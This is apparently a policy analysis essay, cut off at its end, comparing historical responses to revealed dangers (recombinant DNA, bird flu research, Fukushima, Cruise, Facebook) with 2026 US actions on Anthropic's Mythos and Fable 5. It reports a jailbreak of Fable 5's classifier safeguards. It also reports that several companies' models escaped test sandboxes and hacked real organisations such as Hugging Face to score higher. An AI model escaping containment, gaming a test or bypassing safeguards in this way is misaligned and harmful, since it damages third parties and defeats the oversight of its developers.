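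On the same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its first hearing on Harvard's plans for a new genetics laboratory. Two weeks later it voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and it later extended the moratorium by three months. A board of local residents, none with experience in biological research, then met twice a week for four months and recommended that the research go ahead under rules based on the NIH guidelines. The council agreed in February 1977 and rejected the mayor's proposal for a complete ban, Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

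The scientists' caution seems to have made Cambridge residents more suspicious. Bob Neer, who later helped write the city's rules for private companies, told Cambridge Day (2026) that people saw the voluntary pause as an admission of guilt because they assumed researchers wouldn't have accepted limits on harmless work. An AI developer that pauses a project and explains why could expect a similar reaction. But the rules Cambridge adopted were only slightly stricter than the NIH's, and biotechnology companies later came there partly because the city had settled how it would regulate them.

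Congress considered at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA research between 1976 and 1979 and passed none. Members disagreed about whether scientists could regulate themselves and whether local governments should have the final say. Some of the biologists who had first warned of the dangers now thought the research was safe, and Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories* describes their campaign against the strictest parts of Kennedy's bill. Harvard lobbied for federal rules that would override local ones, then withdrew its support for one bill when an amendment weakened that provision, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. The NIH guidelines were already in force, which made a law seem less urgent.

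The NIH relaxed its rules in January 1979, after experiments with *E. coli* had caused no known harm, and relaxed them much further in the early 1980s. Gwern warns against treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety, but these officials had more evidence than one near miss. They had several years of experiments under containment, and NIH researchers had deliberately put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that it infected mice far less readily than the virus itself did. Commercial interest was also growing. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Yi finds that by the late 1970s arguments about patents and competition were increasingly overshadowing those about safety. It is hard to say how much of the relaxation came from evidence and how much from commercial interest, since both favoured it.

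### Bird flu research

In 2011, biologists again revealed a danger, this time after their experiments had succeeded. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had separately created forms of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but had rarely spread between people.

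In December 2011, a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish two flu studies without the details needed to repeat them. The following month, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in similar work, which they eventually extended to about a year. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and late that month the US government introduced a policy for reviewing dangerous research that it funded. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June, so anyone could read how to do the experiments while the researchers' pause was still in effect.

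The US government responded more strictly in October 2014, when it stopped new funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous and asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. Several accidents had embarrassed federal laboratories that summer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had possibly exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax and had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus. The accidents did not involve the ferret experiments, but they made it much harder to argue that laboratories could contain any virus they created. This sequence fits the research DeLeo and colleagues cite on the importance of accumulated events.

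The government lifted the funding pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review, which in practice covered very few projects. It wrote a broader policy in 2024 that was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for dangerous research of this kind in the meantime. The administration missed that deadline. By then, the suspicion that COVID-19 had escaped from a Chinese laboratory had given the issue political force it lacked in 2011. Scientists still disagree about whether it did escape from one, so a government can evidently restore a restriction without agreement about what caused a disaster.

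### Fukushima in Germany and France

The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant is closer to an experiment, because several countries learned the same shocking news at the same time. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the plant's power, and three reactors melted down. Birkland notes that the accident revived debates about nuclear power in many countries, which came to different conclusions.

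Germany's Chancellor, Angela Merkel, had extended the life of the country's reactors only months before the accident. Within days of it, her government ordered the seven oldest reactors offline for three months, and they never restarted. At the end of June, parliament voted by a large majority to close all the others by 2022. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then disrupted Germany's gas supply, so the country kept its last three reactors running a few months past the deadline and shut them in April 2023.

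France had far more reactors than Germany and kept nearly all of them. Its nuclear regulator ordered improvements, such as emergency generators that could survive an extreme flood or earthquake. A law in 2015 set a target of reducing nuclear power from about three-quarters of electricity to half by 2025, but the government postponed the target and parliament abolished it in 2023. The only plant to close was Fessenheim, which shut its two reactors in 2020. By then President Macron was considering building new reactors.

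The tsunami revealed little about German reactors that experts didn't already know, and neither Germany nor France faces tsunamis on the Japanese scale. But their politics differed. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement that had grown after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and an earlier government had already passed a phase-out law in 2002. Merkel could return to a policy that Germans had debated for years, just before a state election in which the Greens were doing well. France had no comparable plan, depended much more on nuclear electricity, and had a mostly state-owned power company.

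This is probably the best evidence that persuasion has to come before the event, but it doesn't show that persuasion was the main reason for the difference. Closing the reactors would have cost France far more than it cost Germany, and a French government might have refused even if the country had had a strong anti-nuclear movement. A country whose economy depended on frontier AI might react to an AI accident as France did to Fukushima, by ordering better safeguards and continuing to use it.

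The German case also shows that a government can order a shutdown without a secure legal basis. Merkel's government based the three-month shutdown on a clause in existing nuclear law. German courts ruled that the order against one plant, Biblis, was unlawful, but long after parliament had voted for permanent closure. The state later paid power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation for the phase-out.

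### Cruise and the missing part of the story

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department said Cruise showed it video only up to the car's first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection, but had not told the officials about the dragging. The law firm blamed bad leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators more than a deliberate plan to deceive.

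On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a fine. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

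The department was able to suspend Cruise's permits only three weeks after the accident because it had issued them and its rules already allowed it to suspend them, so no legislator had to vote. Fewer companies opposed the decision because it applied to Cruise alone. California withdrew one company's product without restricting the technology, and Cruise's rival Waymo kept its permits and expanded.

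The suspension's role in the end of the business is less clear. General Motors cited cost and growing competition, and Cruise had resumed some testing in other states by then. But losing more than a year in its most important city can't have helped it compete. The accident alone might have led to a recall or a shorter suspension. Cruise's incomplete account gave regulators a reason to distrust everything else it told them, which suggests that partial disclosure can hurt a company more than a full account or a poor but honest one.

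### Facebook's leaked research

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of internal documents before leaving the company in 2021. The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on them in September. The most widely discussed finding came from Facebook's own researchers, who had reported that Instagram made body-image problems worse for about one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that reporters had taken the research out of context and that many girls had said Instagram helped them.

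Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee in October, and senators from both parties praised her. Facebook had already paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram. In February 2022, senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to reduce certain harms to minors. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House of Representatives did not vote on it before the session ended. Four years after the leak, Congress had not passed a comprehensive law on social media or children's safety online.

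The leak had nearly everything campaigners might want, since it came from inside the company, rested on the company's own data, and concerned children, whom both parties said they cared about. But no federal agency had clear authority to order changes to Instagram's design, so any broad restriction needed a new law. Technology companies lobbied against the bill. Civil liberties groups also opposed it because they feared platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid liability, and some Republican leaders in the House shared that concern. As it had after Columbine, Congress found that much of what worried people involved protected speech.

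The European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the British government had published a draft online safety bill in May 2021, both before the leak. Haugen gave evidence to both parliaments in autumn 2021, and the European law passed in 2022 and the British one in 2023. The leak probably helped the laws' supporters, but it can't have caused the proposals. Dozens of American states also sued Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, in October 2023 under existing consumer-protection and child-privacy laws.

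### What made restriction more likely

| Case | Was harm visible? | Was a legal power ready? | Was a policy already drafted? | Who opposed restriction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | No | Yes, through NIH funding | No, scientists had to write one | Many biologists and universities |
| H5N1 research | No, but accidents followed in 2014 | Yes, through federal funding | Only in part | Many flu researchers |
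| Fukushima: Germany | Yes, in Japan | Yes, though courts later faulted its use | Yes, the 2002 phase-out | Power companies |
| Fukushima: France | Yes, in Japan | Yes | No agreed plan for closure | The government and the power industry |
| Cruise | Yes, one serious injury | Yes, through permits | Yes, the rules for suspension | Mainly Cruise |
| Facebook | Partly, in statistics and personal accounts | Only for narrow claims | Not in Congress | Technology companies and civil liberties groups |

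Visible harm predicts restriction poorly in these cases. Biologists stopped their recombinant DNA experiments before the research had injured anyone, while France kept its reactors after French television showed the explosions at Fukushima. This is evidence against the view that a warning event has to be vivid. A small expert community can act on a hypothetical danger, perhaps because its members understand the danger without seeing it.

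Whether officials already have the legal power to act seems to matter more. Every official restriction that came quickly used an existing power, while Congress failed to pass a general law on either genetic engineering or social media. Having the power isn't enough if the government doesn't want to use it, as France shows. For frontier AI, American regulators have no general permit to suspend, because developers don't need one to train or release a model. Developers also don't depend on research grants as biologists do.

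In 1974 most biologists worked at universities, and a delay to their research meant losing time and perhaps the credit for a discovery. Companies with investors and large data centres would lose much more. Even biologists came to support restriction less as their work became more commercially valuable and the evidence about its risks became more reassuring.

The restrictions on research were also temporary. The flu researchers' voluntary pause lasted about a year, the federal funding pause about three, and the strictest NIH guidelines for recombinant DNA less than three. Germany's closures lasted because operators began dismantling the plants, which made reopening them extremely expensive. A pause in training AI models would be much easier to reverse, since a developer could keep its computers and staff and resume training.

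### The cases nobody remembers

Historians write about Asilomar because the scientists there took the unusual step of agreeing to restrict their own research. If biologists had ignored Berg's letter and continued their experiments, few people would now discuss it. Anyone who relies on famous examples will therefore tend to overestimate how often revealed dangers lead to restriction. Birkland admits that research on focusing events has a similar problem, because scholars choose fields in which disasters have already attracted attention.

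Two publications in biology revealed capabilities at least as frightening as those that prompted the research pauses of 1974 and 2012, but neither led to a similar pause. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding a single gene to mousepox had produced a virus that killed even some vaccinated mice, which suggested a way to make smallpox more dangerous. In 2005 American scientists published the recreation of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. Worry about this kind of research helped lead the US government to create its biosecurity advisory board.

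A better estimate would start from a list of disclosures, chosen without regard to what happened next, and count how many led to restrictions within a fixed period. Birkland suggests looking at the two years after an event, but a two-year window starting at the ferret experiments would miss the 2014 funding pause. The list would also have to include warnings that reached almost no one. Pollack's unsent letter of 1971 is known largely because its subject later became famous, and similar letters about technologies that never became controversial may still be in their authors' files.

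## How did the US government respond to Mythos and Fable 5 in 2026?

When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was dangerously good at hacking, the US government took eight weeks to produce a voluntary testing scheme. In June, officials heard privately about a way around the safeguards on a related model, Fable 5, and forced it off the market about a day later. They could act this quickly because Fable was already on sale and the Commerce Department had a power over exports that it could use at once. But officials would have had little reason to fear a weakness in Fable if Anthropic hadn't told them in April what the technology behind it could do.

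### The announcement of Mythos

On 20 March the White House published a framework for AI legislation that would have left American companies largely free to develop AI, to help them stay ahead of China. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026) notes that the framework still called for agencies able to understand what frontier models can do and how that affects national security. It was unclear whether that understanding could ever lead to a release being delayed.

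Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a complete attack without human help. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, some of them 27 years old. Anthropic decided not to release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to 12 American technology and financial companies so that they could repair their software before hackers found the same flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that about 40 more American software companies joined later, in consultation with US security agencies.

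The government at first responded only with meetings. Three days after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called finance leaders together to discuss the threat to banks. On 17 April the administration met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. That month Vice President JD Vance held a call with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Gokmen (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, writes that a White House briefing had alarmed Vance, who warned the executives that local governments weren't prepared for the attacks such models could enable.

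Officials then asked Anthropic to pause extending Mythos access to more operators of critical digital infrastructure. According to Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, the expansion of Glasswing was blocked on 30 April. The administration later approved a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas. No statute required Anthropic to get this approval, but in practice it now needed it to give the model to more customers. The pause delayed access for operators who were among those who most needed to find flaws in their own systems.

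### The order that Trump cancelled

By early May the White House was considering an executive order on the most advanced models. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), most of the draft dealt with the government's own defences. It would have expanded the hiring of cybersecurity staff and set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It would also have let developers choose to give the government a powerful model up to 90 days before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein call this about as modest an intervention as the federal government could have written.

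Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, and more than 60 other Trump supporters on the populist right urged the president to go further and make testing mandatory.

The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony for Trump's AI executive order on 21 May, but cancelled it about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, who had recently stepped down as the White House's AI "czar", had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's worry that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies and let China take the lead. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump also spoke with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI in the hours before the cancellation. Musk publicly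 disputed that he had pressed the administration to shelve the order, according to PYMNTS. But OpenAI supported the order, according to a source quoted by Semafor.

Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. The reported objections were about licensing, speed and competition, not whether Mythos could do what Anthropic had described, so everyone involved could have believed the disclosure and still disagreed about the order.

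### The order that Trump signed

On 29 May, Lee wrote that federal regulation of AI safety was on indefinite hold. Four days later, Trump signed a revised order, Executive Order 14409, without a ceremony. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found only two notable differences from the draft: a shorter period of government access and a larger role for the Commerce Secretary.

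| Provision | Draft cancelled on 21 May | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access to a model before other trusted partners get it | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Must developers take part? | No | No |
| Does it authorise licensing? | No, expressly | No, expressly |
| Who leads on deciding which models it covers? | National Security Agency (NSA) | NSA |
| Commerce Department's part | The agencies consult the head of its standards institute | They consult the Commerce Secretary, through the head of the institute |

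Some industry officials had wanted a limit of 14 days. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who used to be Vance's counsel, called the cut to 30 days a minor win for the industry. In his view, Sacks delayed the order but lost the larger argument, because Trump signed practically the same document.

The shorter period probably matters less than it seems, because it ends when the developer gives the model to its first outside partners, which may be well before the public gets it. A ninety-day review period would also have been hard for the government to manage. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that companies recently released six models in three months, and they doubt that the government's testing centre has enough staff for so many overlapping reviews.

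*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary scheme. It also told them to help public bodies and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to the most capable models where appropriate. The public warning about Mythos therefore led to an order meant partly to give more people the government trusted access to such models.

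### Amazon's report about Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was available to everyone and relied on safeguards that included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Anthropic warned at the launch that no developer could prevent every jailbreak (a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to stop).

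Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak within days and told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent directly. Jassy did so the same day, but also said that the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models were a concern. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it was unlikely to exaggerate Fable's faults, though it also sells computing services to customers who might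 be attacked.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos. A letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic now needed a licence to make either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees, and could face criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

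Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company said that officials had described the evidence only verbally, and that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some software and fix any flaws. The flaws Fable found were minor and already known.

At the end of the month, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The company had not mentioned this code in its first statement. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the code, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's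 report at Anthropic's invitation, also thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that network defenders normally ask.

The closest thing to an official explanation came the next day in a social media post by Sacks, who by then co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks claimed the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the problem. Both accounts could be partly true if Anthropic declined to take Fable offline that morning but was willing to improve its safeguards later.

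### Why the Commerce Department could act in a day

American export law covers technology as well as physical goods. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The Commerce Department must normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it controls something new, but it can skip this by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. It had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

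A bill would have needed majorities in both houses of Congress, but that can't fully explain why general rules moved more slowly than the June letter, because Trump's executive order needed only his signature and still took eight weeks. The order affected every frontier developer, and a leaked draft and a planned ceremony gave its opponents time to call the president. The June letter was confidential and applied to one company, which had an afternoon to argue against it. That company's rivals had much less reason to object to the letter than to a general rule.

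The legal basis for the letter was doubtful. After Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the provisions the department had cited. One concerns military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals of every country. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

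It isn't clear that people who use Fable receive an export. They send a question over the internet and get an answer, but never see the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department had treated cloud computing as a service that export rules don't cover, and had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. The department could argue that foreign companies can copy a model by training another on a very large number of its answers. Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer containing instructions for a cyberattack might itself be controlled technology. But in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

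These doubts did not prevent the shutdown. The first lawsuit came on 23 June, 11 days after the models went offline. As with Germany's closure of its Biblis reactors after Fukushima, the government could act much faster than a court could decide whether the action was legal.

Executive Order 14409 offered no protection either. Its promise not to create a licensing requirement restricts only what officials can do under that part of the order, so ten days later the Commerce Department could still require a licence under a different law. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without an orderly process the White House would improvise under pressure and probably go too far. The executive order was in place by 12 June, but the agencies still had seven weeks to design the process.

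### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but talks stalled within days. Officials reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after less than three weeks offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models, rapid warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing and research. The Next Web's *US lifts export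 controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* presents these security commitments as the reason the department dropped the licence requirement.

Foreign nationals could use Fable again when it returned worldwide in July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what, if anything, Anthropic had changed to address the department's concerns about their access. Officials probably would not have allowed the worldwide return if they had mainly wanted to keep the model from foreigners, so the nationality rule looks more like the legal means of getting Fable offline than the directive's main purpose.

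The settlement replaced a shutdown with closer pre-release review, and the government soon treated OpenAI similarly. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in late June only to a small group of approved customers. Lutnick said in his statement on Fable that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, although Trump's order had disclaimed any power to require approval.

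### Rival explanations for the government's behaviour

The simplest explanation is that officials were afraid of cyberattacks, particularly on banks. This explains the Treasury's unusual role. Bessent called in the finance leaders in April, the order gave the Treasury a clearinghouse for software flaws, and the White House sent Jassy to Bessent in June. Fear of attacks doesn't explain why the government acted against Anthropic alone, even though Jassy had warned about every developer's models.

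An administration official told Axios that other models did not threaten national security because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. That answer is reasonable if Amazon's technique might have unlocked the underlying model's full abilities, but much weaker if it unlocked only what Haiku could already do.

Many observers suspected that the June directive was revenge for an earlier contract dispute. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had asked for a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States. When the talks failed, the administration told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label no American business had received before, and barred military contractors from using its models in their work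 for the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump called the company's people "leftwing nut jobs". After the June directive, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that every day proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

Sacks and a White House official both denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Relations had improved after Mythos, and the administration approved most of Glasswing's expansion. A government that wanted to punish Anthropic would probably have kept Fable offline for longer, especially with the company preparing to sell shares to the public. The dispute may have mattered more by making officials impatient. One official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that colleagues who had argued for giving Anthropic another chance now felt betrayed, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking said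 the company's first response to the jailbreak was that it wasn't a real issue. Anthropic seems to have lost officials' trust by telling them, perhaps correctly, that the problem was minor, whereas Cruise lost a regulator's trust by leaving out part of what happened in an accident.

Anthropic's candour at the launch may also have hurt the company. It had warned publicly that Fable could be jailbroken, as every model can be. The administration official said that Anthropic had known this and released Fable anyway, and the warning became evidence of recklessness. Other developers could conclude that it is safer to say less about the limits of their safeguards.

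Officials also worried about who already had Mythos. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the 111 the administration had approved, according to the *Washington Post* as relayed by Herrera and Nolan. They included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The administration threatened export controls over Mythos a couple of weeks before imposing them. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had cut off the telecommunications firm's access without any such threat. The NSA was already pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the matter who said suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the directive. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their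 talks about the jailbreak.

If the NSA was already asking for controls, Amazon's report was only part of the cause. It probably explains when the government acted and why it included Fable, which had been on sale for three days. Officials had threatened controls once before and not imposed them, so they might well have held back again without new evidence. But if they had trusted the company, the same report might have led only to a few phone calls and a software update.

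Voter concern explains less of the government's response. GZERO Media argued in April that voters' worries about jobs and data centres could push Trump towards regulation, and the letter from Bannon and others suggests that some of Trump's coalition wanted it. Yet Trump cancelled a very mild order, then signed its successor in private, which would do little to reassure worried voters. Public opinion also moves too slowly to explain a decision that officials made overnight. It may have made regulation seem less politically risky to the White House over the spring, but none of the detailed accounts of 11 and 12 June describe officials discussing voters.

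The government also wanted to use the technology. The White House became much friendlier after Amodei's visit in April, and GZERO Media suggests this was possibly because it wanted access to Mythos, which the country's main civilian cybersecurity agency didn't yet have. By June the NSA had tested the model on the government's own networks. On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA, had told a private briefing that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* stresses that this was an authorised test and that the NSA has made no statement about it.

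The directive was consistent with a wish to reserve the models for American use. On paper, it left Americans free to use them, and selected American organisations and agencies were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. Anthropic's promises of early access and computing power gave the government more of what it wanted, but that doesn't show the government imposed the controls to get them. Officials could have asked for both without a shutdown, and Anthropic had been cooperating with government testers for nearly two years.

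On balance, officials were ready to intervene because they feared what Mythos could do, and they acted that Friday because of Amazon's report. They gave Anthropic 90 minutes, probably because they distrusted the company. This assessment relies heavily on anonymous sources with reputations to protect. Amazon's report would matter much less if evidence showed that officials had drafted the directive before Amazon called.

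### Would the same standard halt every release?

Anthropic's main objection was that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no developer could release anything, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. It distinguishes these, which unlock one kind of behaviour, from universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of dangerous abilities. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, despite thousands of hours of testing by the company, the US and British governments and outside groups.

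The administration could reply that the danger of a bypass depends on how capable the model is behind its safeguards. Anthropic had itself said that models of the Mythos class were too dangerous for the public without protection, and Fable was the same model as Mythos 5 with better protection. Officials who learned on a Thursday night that someone had got past part of that protection could not know by Friday whether the same method would lead further. If they wrongly chose to wait, attackers could use the model against banks and power companies, and nobody could undo the damage. The harm from acting needlessly would be smaller, since Anthropic and its customers would lose a few weeks, as they did.

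That is a good argument for a short suspension while experts examine the evidence, but a weaker one for demanding perfect safeguards before the model could return. It also understates the harm of withdrawal. People who protect computer networks lost Fable too, and could not use it to find flaws before criminals did. Removing the strongest model also does little to prevent attacks that weaker ones already make possible. That week, Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, showed that a less capable Claude model could produce working ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay.

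The official who spoke to Axios said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first strengthen its own defences. This rule would at first have applied only to Anthropic, but every frontier developer is trying to build a model that good, so it would soon apply to them all. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the controls as effectively a licensing regime that could spread to other companies.

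The government did not hold Fable to the standard Anthropic feared. It let the model return while the company still said people would find more jailbreaks. According to Anthropic, researchers at the government's testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. That makes the government's demand for withdrawal within 90 minutes harder to justify.

Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what people can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's test results, Amazon's technique would score very low for added capability. An official who had seen such a score on 11 June might have asked for a fix and left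 Fable online. But the developer usually knows most about its own model and has the most to gain from a low score, so officials would need their own testers to check the score quickly.

Days before the directive, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protections against political favouritism. Anthropic therefore accepted that the government could stop a release, but objected to the lack of published criteria and fair procedure. Rozenshtein likewise concludes that if the government is going to block and unblock frontier models, Congress will have to set the standards and the process.

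## Why had the incidents and warnings of late 2026 produced no federal law?

By early December 2026, Congress had set no standards for frontier models, although developers had been reporting for more than four months that their systems had broken into other organisations' networks, and several of their leaders had asked for binding rules. President Trump opposed such rules, as did the Republican who controlled the House's agenda. Members of Congress who wanted a law disagreed about what to put in it. The disclosures did lead to bills, one within two days, and OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their own work.

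### What the companies reported

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test. Common Dreams reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased one. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks because the test measured how well they could carry out cyberattacks in a closed environment. The models found a way onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face to get data that would help them score higher. OpenAI later acknowledged that they had reached four other public services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

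Anthropic then disclosed three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered real organisations' systems. Meta said one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test gave it internet access. In September Google confirmed that its models had also entered real companies' systems.

That month, warnings came from former Anthropic employees as well as from test results. Jacob Coxon resigned and accused companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier, said the companies were underinvesting in safety.

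On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for slower progress. The Los Angeles Times article *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) presents it as a response to Coxon, whose message had spread widely, but Amodei's essay gives two other reasons. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successors. The other was the Hugging Face breach, which had injured nobody and cost little, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside each frontier developer, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits, and that the US then seek an agreement with China. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk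 said they agreed.

The appeals became more specific on 30 November, when Amodei outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release. Companies could not use a much more capable model to help develop its successor for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), which describes all these statements,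 notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

### Trump's response

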